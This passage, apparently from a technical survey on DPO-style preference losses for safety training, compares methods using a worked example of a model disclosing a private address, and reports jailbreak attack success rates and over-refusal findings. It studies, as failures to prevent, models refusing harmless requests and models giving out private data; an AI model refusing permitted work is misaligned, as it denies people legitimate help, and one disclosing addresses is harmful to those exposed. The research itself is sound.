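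Their final recipe is simpler. It takes the worst of five random samples as the dispreferred response and the best of the whole pool as the preferred one. They describe the worst of five as a proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but on average it lies much closer to $\mu - \sigma$. The recipe works anyway, probably because the exact position between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu - \sigma$ matters little. Performance rose steadily for three of the four models as the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, and for the fourth it fell only at the last step.

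The very worst samples make poor negatives. Pairs of the best and worst responses reached the lowest training loss but not the highest win rate, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to outliers. Their mathematical argument is weaker. They put the reward model's scores into the logistic function and conclude that the learning signal vanishes when the reward gap is wide. But the weight in DPO depends on the policy's own margin, which starts at zero regardless of the reward gap. A simpler possible explanation is that the worst of 200 samples are often broken in some obvious way, so the policy learns to avoid faults it rarely commits.

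With safety data, the lowest-scoring samples may be the ones that matter. Suppose that of 200 responses to the address request, 198 are refusals whose rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while two give the address and score −6. Over the whole pool, $\mu$ is −0.06 and $\sigma$ is about 1.16, so $\mu - 2\sigma$ is about −2.4, and the response nearest that value is a refusal. The rule would discard both disclosures and pair two refusals. Pairs like this made models more compliant in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. A developer can avoid this by sorting the samples into safe and unsafe ones before applying any rule based on the average.

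### Pairs with nearly equal ratings

Some researchers discard pairs whose scores are close. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, which again uses general chat data, measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between its two rating scores. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, win rates fell as the rating gaps narrowed.

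MixDPO, the paper's curriculum, runs DPO on pairs whose gap is above a threshold, starting with the widest, then switches to SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, about 7,400 of the 61,000 pairs go to SFT. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all pairs. The gain depended heavily on the threshold. At 1.0 the win rate was 6.5%, and at 1.5, which sends about half of the data to SFT, it was 3.8%, the same as before preference training. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the same model won 16.6% of comparisons after MixDPO and 20.4% after DPO, although the paper claims consistent improvement.

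The switch makes sense for general chat. When two good answers have nearly equal ratings, the label may be close to arbitrary, so there is little reason to lower the probability of the rejected one. Imitating the preferred answer does no harm even if the other was slightly better. But with safety data, both answers may be bad. In the pair that prefers A to E, SFT would directly teach the policy to give out the address. Before using this method on safety pairs, a developer would have to check that each preferred response is acceptable in itself, not just better than its partner.

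### Pairs with nearly identical wording

A pair can have a wide reward gap and still be too close in wording. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, encountered this problem with tool calling, in which a model writes a structured command for another program. They had a model add a particular error to each correct command, such as a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type. This left no doubt about which command was better, but the two differed by only a few tokens.

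DPO failed on these pairs. Cui and colleagues report that the gradient shrank almost to zero and that the correct commands became less likely along with the faulty ones. The structure of the loss explains most of this. The shared opening cancels, as it does in any pair. After the error, the same tokens follow almost the same context, so the pushes to raise and lower their probability nearly cancel too. This leaves a small push on the few tokens that differ and a remainder from the shared ending. That remainder can work against the preferred response, as in the tweet experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Cui and colleagues therefore switched to a loss that scores each response separately.

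The pair that prefers C to D has the same structure. D contains the address in the middle, and the text after it is identical to C's. If the address came at the end, no shared text would follow it and only the extra words would affect the loss. The algebra supports that arrangement, but the tool-calling experiment did not test it. CLAIR's revisions kept much of the original wording and gave good results with a suitable loss, so the failure does not count against all edited pairs.

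### Does the preferred response matter more?

So far the preferred response has mostly stayed fixed. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied both responses and concluded that the quality of the preferred one matters far more than that of the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open chat model with no prior preference training, on about 42,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers, from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

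| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for the dispreferred response. A better preferred response also widens the reward gap, so Pan and colleagues tested quality and gap separately. Raising the quality of the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. Widening the gap with identical preferred responses added only 0.8 and 1.4. The grid results from Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this. With the dispreferred response fixed at $\mu - 2\sigma$, the win rate for Llama-3-8B instruct rose from 29.6 to 48.2 as the preferred response moved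 from $\mu - \sigma$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$.

Pan and colleagues also identify a case in which the dispreferred response hardly matters. Suppose the preferred responses are fixed, and the dispreferred ones are always fresh samples from the current policy. Because the policy's probabilities sum to one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

While the weight stays near one half, the downward pushes therefore average to zero, and DPO is close to SFT on the preferred responses. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on the same responses scored 35.8. The result doesn't extend to the more common practice of sampling the dispreferred responses once, before training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues showed that DPO can then make a model worse even when SFT on the same preferred responses improves it.

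### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They propose that a policy can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if both are worse than its own. In their simplest experiment, which counted bold headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per response before training, and the training responses contained only two or three.

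| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the policy towards the examples, while DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the two responses and far past both, until nearly every word was a heading. Training on responses with at most three headings produced responses with 81. This also shows the limit of Pan and colleagues' theorem that DPO cannot change the probability of a response that is absent from the data. The theorem assumes that each response's probability can move independently of the others, which is not true of a real model.

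The same pattern appeared in ordinary chat data, with smaller effects. Geng and colleagues removed all responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its average over eight general benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT on the preferred responses, but rose to 64.5 with DPO on the pairs. In a second test, they trained the model to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model. Its average rose to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. Gains of half a point are small, but the reversal suggests that the direction of the difference between the paired responses caused them.

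They then applied the idea at a larger scale to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote every preferred response, and one with 1.5 billion wrote every dispreferred response, with no judge to compare them. The trained model matched the official Tülu 3 model on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the official recipe used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings.

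### Testing whether the two accounts agree

A formula from Pan and colleagues shows that the two accounts are compatible. Let $\pi_+$ be the distribution from which the preferred responses come and $\pi_-$ the distribution from which the dispreferred ones come. If the two are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

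The formula contains only the ratio of the two distributions, so a weak source of preferred responses can still improve the policy if the source of dispreferred responses produces the unwanted behaviour even more often. The table shows this for two invented sources that both give out the address more often than the policy does.

| | A: gives address | B: flat refusal | C: declines and helps |
|---|---|---|---|
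| Policy before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Source of preferred responses | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Source of dispreferred responses | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 15% | 25% | 60% |

Successful SFT on the preferred responses would raise disclosures from 60% to 65%. DPO would cut them to 36% or 15%, because C is four times as common among the preferred responses as among the dispreferred ones. Pan and colleagues call it intuitively unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than the preferred responses it is trained on, but this is possible under their formula.

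The formula assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, so it can't be used to predict the size of the improvement in practice. The two groups still disagree on that question. Pan and colleagues found that a wider gap between the two responses added little once the preferred responses were fixed. Geng and colleagues report that the size of the gap matters most, provided the preferred response isn't much worse than the policy's own. The groups may disagree because they measured different things. Pan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, which scores the overall impression an answer makes, and a policy can raise that score considerably by imitating polished responses. Geng and colleagues averaged over benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, where imitating a weak model's answers lowers performance.

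Both groups used general data, and there are good reasons to be careful with weak pairs for safety. Geng and colleagues label each response only by which model wrote it, and in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, recipes that did this had some of the highest attack success rates. Taking both responses from the same model family may leave fewer stylistic cues than pairing GPT-4o with a small policy, but neither study tested this on harmful requests. The heading experiment also suggests that a policy can go further than the preferred responses do. If these are only slightly more cautious than the dispreferred ones, the policy could become cautious enough to refuse harmless requests, even though no response in the data does.

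## Changing the loss to treat the two responses differently

In DPO, a single weight scales both the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one. Better pairs can limit the harm this does. A developer can also change the loss to treat the two responses differently. The table compares the main variants of the loss.

| Loss | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Reference model |
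|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Push up, fading as the margin grows | Push down with the same weight | Yes |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | As DPO, up to a fixed target | As DPO, up to a fixed target | Yes |
| Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) | Push up, averaged per token | Push down, averaged per token | No |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | SFT, plus a contrast of odds | Contrast of odds | No |
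| CPO | SFT, plus a contrast | Contrast | No |
| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) | Push up, no partner needed | Push down, no partner needed | Yes |
| DPO with an SFT term | Extra push up that doesn't fade with the margin | As DPO | Yes |
| DPO-Positive (DPOP) | Extra push up if it becomes less likely than at the start | As DPO | Yes |
| APO-zero | Push up with its own weight | Push down with its own weight | Yes |
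| APO-down | No push at first, then down | Stronger push down | Yes |
| Bounded DPO | As DPO | Push down that soon fades | Yes, mixed with the policy |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Not used | Push down, fading | Yes |
| Distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) | Push up on the model's own samples | Push down | Yes |
| DOOR | SFT | NPO | For the dispreferred response only |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | DPO, weighted by part of the response | DPO, weighted by part of the response | Yes |

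### Changing the contrast or dropping the reference model

IPO sets a target for how far the log-ratio between the two responses should move. If $\Delta$ is the movement since training began, the loss is $(\Delta - 1/(2\beta))^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. If $\Delta$ exceeds the target, the gradient reduces it, so $\Delta$ can't grow indefinitely on pairs with a single label. But the target can also stop training too early. In the earlier example, the reference log-probabilities were −20 for the preferred response and −15 for the dispreferred one, so a movement of 5 only makes the two equally likely. Both responses can still lose probability, because IPO constrains only the difference between them.

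SimPO, ORPO and CPO need no reference model, which saves memory and computing time. SimPO compares the two responses' average log-probability per token and requires the gap to exceed a set amount. Averaging removes the advantage that a short refusal has over a long one. CPO contrasts the responses' total log-probabilities and ORPO their odds, $p/(1-p)$, and both add an SFT term. At the start of training, all three losses give more weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly, whereas DPO weights every pair equally. The drawback is that these losses don't measure how far the policy has drifted from its starting point.

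KTO doesn't need pairs, only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable. Training pushes the implicit reward of desirable responses above a shared baseline and that of undesirable ones below it. The baseline reflects how far the policy has moved overall from the reference model. This method suits a developer whose reviewers flag single responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that the labels depend on the model, because an answer that would improve a weak model may be worse than what a stronger one already writes.

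### Protecting the preferred response

Four other changes are meant to keep the preferred response from losing probability. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO margin is $r^+ - r^-$.

**An SFT term.** The simplest remedy adds imitation of the preferred response:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

**DPOP.** Pal and colleagues designed this loss for pairs that differ by only a few tokens. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2024 analysis of such losses, describes the same target. DPOP adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

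$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+)\big)$$

**Anchored preference optimisation (APO).** D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give each response its own term. Their APO-zero pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down:

$$L = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

**Bounded DPO.** Cho and colleagues replace the policy's probability of the dispreferred response with a mixture, $\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their aim is to stop a vanishing dispreferred response from dominating the loss:

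$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The next table shows these losses for the policies from the worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$. The brackets contain the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Losses are comparable only within a column.

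| Policy | DPO | With SFT term, α = 0.1 | DPOP, λ = 5 | APO-zero | Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (−20, −15) | 0.693 | 2.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred falls a little (−22, −35) | 0.153 | 2.353 | 0.371 | −0.331 | 0.761 |
| Only preferred moves (−2, −15) | 0.153 | 0.353 | 0.153 | −0.358 | 0.153 |
| Both fall far (−40, −53) | 0.153 | 4.153 | 8.200 | −0.097 | 2.066 |

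DPO can't distinguish between the last three policies, whereas the other losses are all lowest when only the preferred response's probability changes. But in the second row, where the preferred response has become less probable, the SFT term, DPOP and APO-zero still give a lower loss than at the start. To reverse that, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.27, or $\lambda$ in DPOP would have to exceed 9.

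#### How strong the SFT term should be

The total upward push on the preferred response is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta) + \alpha$. Cho and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ as common settings. With these, the SFT term initially pushes 20 times as hard as DPO, and the ratio grows as DPO's push fades, so training consists largely of imitation. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the SFT term drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and took the policy far from the reference model. Any strong imitation term would encourage memorisation over that many passes on so little data, so the effect should be milder in an ordinary run.

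The scale of $\alpha$ also depends on whether the software sums or averages the SFT term over tokens. If it averages, $\alpha = 1$ on a 100-token response is equivalent to $\alpha = 0.01$ in the formula above.

The SFT term prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' SORRY-Bench experiment. But the term raises the probability of whichever response is labelled preferred, so it is dangerous when both responses in a pair are harmful.

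#### What DPOP and Bounded DPO guarantee

DPOP penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability but doesn't rule it out. At $\lambda = 5$, a fall of 2 in the preferred response's log-probability can be offset by a fall of 12 in the dispreferred response's. Cho and colleagues object more generally that the DPOP loss can still approach its minimum by driving the dispreferred response's probability towards zero. In their run with the small Qwen model, though, DPOP did raise the preferred responses' probability and stayed close to the reference model.

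Bounded DPO does provide a floor. At the start, the mixture equals the reference model. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then $\pi_\theta(y^+)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)$ is at least $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)$. Since $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)$ can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)$, it follows that

$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \geq (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

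At $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred response's probability can fall by at most half. This guarantee applies to a single pair whose loss keeps falling, but in a real run, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

The floor has a drawback for safety training. The downward push on the dispreferred response includes the factor $\lambda\pi_\theta(y^-)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)$, which is 0.5 at the start but only 0.09 once that response has a tenth of its original probability. A 100-token response reaches that point when each token's log-probability falls by 0.023. After that, Bounded DPO mostly raises the probability of the preferred response and does little to suppress the harmful one.

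Cho and colleagues tested instruction following and mathematics, not safety. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, the small Qwen model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with the SFT term, 26.5 with DPOP and 27.2 with Bounded DPO. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.7, 73.5, 72.5 and 74.3, respectively. The order of the methods is uncertain because they ran each setting once and a score on this test has a standard error of almost two points.

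#### When the preferred response should fall

APO also covers the case where the preferred response is worse than what the policy already writes. APO-down lowers both responses, and the dispreferred one more:

$$L = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested both versions on the general datasets described earlier. APO-down did best on the ranked samples from other models, where about 80% of the preferred responses came from models weaker than the policy. On CLAIR's revisions, APO-zero did best and APO-down made the model worse. Both versions did worse than plain SFT on the pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the preferred response and the policy's own as the rejected one.

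APO-zero doesn't immediately prevent displacement. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so its first step has the same direction as DPO's. The two methods differ later because each of APO-zero's pushes weakens as its own response's reward moves away from zero. When $r^+ = -0.2$ and $r^- = -2$, as in the second row of the table above, APO-zero pushes the preferred response up 2.4 times as hard as it pushes the other down, while DPO would still push both equally hard.

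APO-down needs particular care with safety data. Suppose the policy usually writes C (declines and helps), but the dataset ranks B (refuses flatly) above A (gives the address). Lowering the probability of both A and B makes sense if that probability moves to C, but no term in the loss moves it there.

### Training on bad responses alone

Some losses leave out the preferred response. Much of the work on these losses concerns unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which maximises the SFT loss on the unwanted responses and so lowers their log-probability.

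Zhang, Lin and colleagues show in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) why this destroys a model. A log-probability has no lower limit, and the push against a response doesn't weaken once the model has stopped producing it, so each step keeps changing parameters that the model also uses for everything else. In their tests, performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and the output became gibberish. Stopping early could avoid the collapse, but they found no reliable pattern for when to stop.

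Their alternative, NPO, is DPO without the preferred term, apart from a constant factor. With $r^-$ again standing for the implicit reward of the dispreferred response, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-r^-)$$

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)^\beta}$$

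The weight starts at 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.24 after the response's log-probability has fallen by 20, and 0.013 after a fall of 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the loss's lower bound, but the bound matters mainly because it makes the weight shrink. NPO still drifts, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so more slowly in a simplified model, where the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

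Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors, using Llama-2-7B-chat. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining data made the model forget them while keeping most of its other abilities. The SFT term also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that it preserved the model's usual sentence patterns while NPO removed particular facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave fluent but false answers. That is acceptable for unlearning, but a model trained this way on response A might give out a false address, which could lead someone to a stranger's home.

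### Replacing the preferred response with the model's own samples

D2O gives the removed probability somewhere to go. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, argue that people can identify a harmful response more reliably than a good one, and that many preferred responses in safety datasets are themselves harmful. They keep the human-labelled dispreferred response and contrast it with $K$ responses that the model wrote. If $\bar r$ is the average implicit reward of those $K$ responses, the loss is

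$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\bar r - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\, r^-\right)$$

Duan and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ and used the original model as the reference for both sides, though the general version allows a different reference model for each. With $K = 11$, one bad sample contributes only an eleventh of the term that raises probability.

Alpaca-7B was trained on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives average scores from a cost model, where lower means less harmful, and from a reward model, where higher means more helpful.

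| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful responses | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| D2O, samples written without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| IPO on human-labelled pairs | 0.55 | −12.21 |
| SimPO on human-labelled pairs | −0.57 | −2.98 |
| Harmful responses only, NPO-type loss | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
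| DPO on D2O's data | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 |

D2O reduced harmfulness most. It needs no human-labelled preferred responses because it trains on the model's own samples, but the result depends heavily on how the model wrote them. Duan and colleagues used instructions, some of them moral, to obtain diverse and less harmful responses. Without these instructions, the improvement almost disappeared, and D2O did worse than the NPO-type loss that used no samples. This is unsurprising, since uninstructed samples from an unsafe model are often harmful, and D2O raises their probability.

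DPO on the same data kept nearly all of the model's original helpfulness, so the averaging in D2O seems to reduce harm further but make the model somewhat less helpful. Gradient ascent hardly changed the model here, and the model's score on the MMLU exam questions was the same as before training. Duan and colleagues describe this result as catastrophic unlearning, but the unchanged score suggests they probably trained too gently to cause a collapse.

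### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) uses results such as NPO and D2O to argue that safety training should concentrate on what people reject. "Via negativa" means proceeding by elimination. The paper is theoretical and includes no new experiments.

According to Cheng, whether one response is better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. A model trained on such comparisons learns surface features that go with approval, such as agreeing with the user. Prohibitions, by contrast, are separate and checkable, such as a ban on responses that contain malware. Each new prohibition rules out more responses without readmitting any. With enough prohibitions, almost any remaining response is acceptable, and the model's general training is enough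 to produce a sensible one.

The address example shows when this works. The untrained model gives the address 60% of the time, refuses flatly 30% of the time and declines helpfully 10% of the time. If training removes every disclosure and the other responses keep their proportions, flat refusals rise to 75% and helpful ones to 25%, and the model is safe. But if the negative examples cover only half of the ways the model discloses the address, the other half rises from 30% to 43% of all responses. A fixed dataset can't correct this, because its examples don't change as the model's probabilities shift. Reinforcement learning can, by sampling again and penalising the disclosures that remain, which may explain why penalising only wrong answers works well in mathematics, one of Cheng's main examples.

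Training a neural network against one response can make another unwanted response more likely, because its responses share parameters. A list of rules doesn't have this problem, since adding a prohibition never allows a response that was already forbidden. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another made the model more likely to comply. Gradient ascent also often produces gibberish, which breaks few prohibitions.

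Prohibitions can depend on context too. Cheng includes revealing private information among the violations a developer could list, but a sentence giving an address is harmful if the address is a private person's and helpful if it is the town hall's. A flat refusal breaks no safety rule, so prohibitions alone can't teach a model to prefer C to B or stop it refusing harmless requests. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone still require positive preferences, and proposes using negative constraints only for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

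The methods cited in support of this argument also do more than lower the probability of bad responses. D2O raises the probability of carefully prompted samples, NPO worked best with SFT on good data, and KTO uses desirable examples as well as undesirable ones. Together they support the narrower conclusion that human labels may be most useful for identifying bad responses, provided that something else in training determines what replaces those responses.

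### Learning to refuse and unlearning harm separately

DOOR, short for dual-objective optimisation for refusal, uses one loss term for the safe response and another for the harmful one. Zhao and colleagues designed it partly because DPO's push towards a safe response shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows. They also object that DPO doesn't restrain responses outside the pair. In their experiments, DPO training made safe responses less likely than under the original model when those responses followed the opening of a harmful answer.

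The DOOR loss combines SFT on the refusal with NPO on the harmful response:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-r^-)$$

In the first term, $y^-_{<k}$ is a short opening of the harmful response, of random length, so the model learns to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. The SFT term no longer depends on the margin, so it keeps raising the refusal's probability until the refusal itself is very likely. To preserve general ability, Zhao and colleagues add SFT on harmless prompts and give it 80% of the total weight.

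A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is the fifth root of the ratio of its probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model. A token that DPO has made 32 times as likely therefore gets a weight of 2.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. The first four columns are attack success rates in different kinds of test. GCG and AutoDAN are automated attacks, and HellaSwag measures common sense.

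| Training | Harmful answer already begun | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

The training data for all four trained models included refusals that followed the opening of a harmful answer. On the test that uses such openings, SFT alone accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO. The NPO term helps more against the two automated attacks. No method made much difference in multi-turn conversations, and on Gemma-2-2B these attacks succeeded more often against DOOR (52.5%) than against DPO (44.6%). W-DOOR did best in the multi-turn test on both models.

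DPO reduced Gemma's general ability more than DOOR did. HellaSwag accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.8% with DPO and to 50.4% with DOOR. These comparisons may overstate DOOR's advantage, because DPO's weight shrinks quickly at the $\beta$ used in these experiments.

The results on over-refusal are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present their XSTest figures as refusal rates on harmless prompts, but XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Every figure they publish matches a whole number of prompts out of 450, and several don't match any whole number out of 250. The rates therefore probably include correct refusals of unsafe prompts. A perfect model would refuse 44.4% of the full set, so DPO's rise from 40.9% to 45.6% could reflect more over-refusal, better recognition of unsafe prompts or both.

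### Weighting parts of a response

W-DOOR weights single tokens, while *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) weights two larger parts of the response, the reasoning and the final answer. The models write out their reasoning first, and sound reasoning may precede an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning a safe one. Such cases made up about 15% of the failures examined. Ordinary DPO trains the model towards or away from the whole response, including the part that was fine.

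They sample several responses from the model, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole. Pairs with a large enough difference in the overall score go into training. If $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harmfulness between the two responses' reasoning and between their answers, the loss is

$$L = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a} L_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a} L_{\text{answer}}$$

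where each part has its own DPO loss. If the reasoning differs by 3 points and the answers by 1, the reasoning gets 75% of the weight. A developer who implements this formula must guard against one case. If the preferred response has better reasoning but a worse answer, the two differences have opposite signs and one weight becomes negative. Minimising the total would then increase that part's loss without limit.

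Across a set of disguised harmful requests, the average attack success rate for Llama-2-7B was 3.4% with the weighted loss and 9.1% with DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.8% and 1.0%. This DPO baseline followed safety SFT without written reasoning, so the reasoning may explain part of the difference. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B that used the same data for both losses, Hu and colleagues still found the weighted version better on safety and MMLU.

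The effect on general ability is less clear. Llama-3.2-3B scored 48.5% on MMLU with the weighted loss and 50.6% with DPO. Mistral-7B scored 54.7% with the weighted loss and 41.5% with DPO, but that DPO score and its standard deviation are identical to those listed for Llama-2-7B, which suggests a copying error. MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Matching the change to the symptom

A developer should log the average log-probability of each response separately, log the KL divergence from the reference model, and regularly read fresh samples, because most of the problems that these losses address are not visible in the margin alone.

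If the preferred responses lose probability and the samples get worse, an SFT term is the first remedy to try, provided that every preferred response is acceptable in itself. It is better to start with a small $\alpha$ and raise it until the probability stops falling. If the fall occurs mainly on pairs with nearly identical wording, DPOP is more targeted, because it penalises only preferred responses that have dropped below their starting probability. If the samples stay good, the probability has probably moved to paraphrases and the loss may need no change.

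If the probability of the preferred responses approaches one while the KL divergence climbs and samples start to repeat phrases from the dataset, the model is probably imitating the data too closely. The remedy is a smaller $\alpha$ or fewer passes over the data. If the probability of the dispreferred responses keeps falling long after the model has stopped producing them, IPO's fixed target or Bounded DPO's weakening gradient can limit the drift, but stopping training earlier takes less effort and is worth trying first.

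Gradient entanglement can also make the probabilities of the safe and harmful responses rise together, even as the margin between them improves. Adding an NPO term on the harmful responses pushes their probability down directly.

A loss that falls almost to zero within a few steps usually indicates a shortcut in the data, such as preferred and rejected responses written by different authors. The model would probably learn the same shortcut under a new loss, so the pairs need to change. If the preferred responses are worse than the policy's own, replacing them with instructed samples from the policy, as in D2O, is safer than using APO-down, which doesn't control which other responses gain probability.

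Over-refusal may not show up in any of these curves. A model that refuses everything can fit a dataset of harmful prompts perfectly under every loss in this section, and only pairs with harmless prompts can correct the over-refusal.

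## Building pairs that teach when to refuse and when to help

If the preferred response in every pair of a safety dataset is a refusal, a policy can fit the data by learning to recognise harmful requests or by learning to refuse everything. Both give the same loss, and refusing everything is easier to learn because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

Models trained only on refusals can quickly learn to refuse harmless prompts too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that handle Arabic this way as a diagnostic, then tested them on AraSafe, a human-written set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. Three of the models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts within 10 training steps (320 examples), and the other two did so within 30 steps. The experiment used SFT, but DPO also pushes up the preferred response, so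 it can have the same effect if that response is always a refusal.

### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Over-refusal also occurs when most of the training data is harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about eliminating jobs at a company resembles one about "terminating" people.

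Their explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are to the first prompt's. Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes had very similar gradients throughout fine-tuning.

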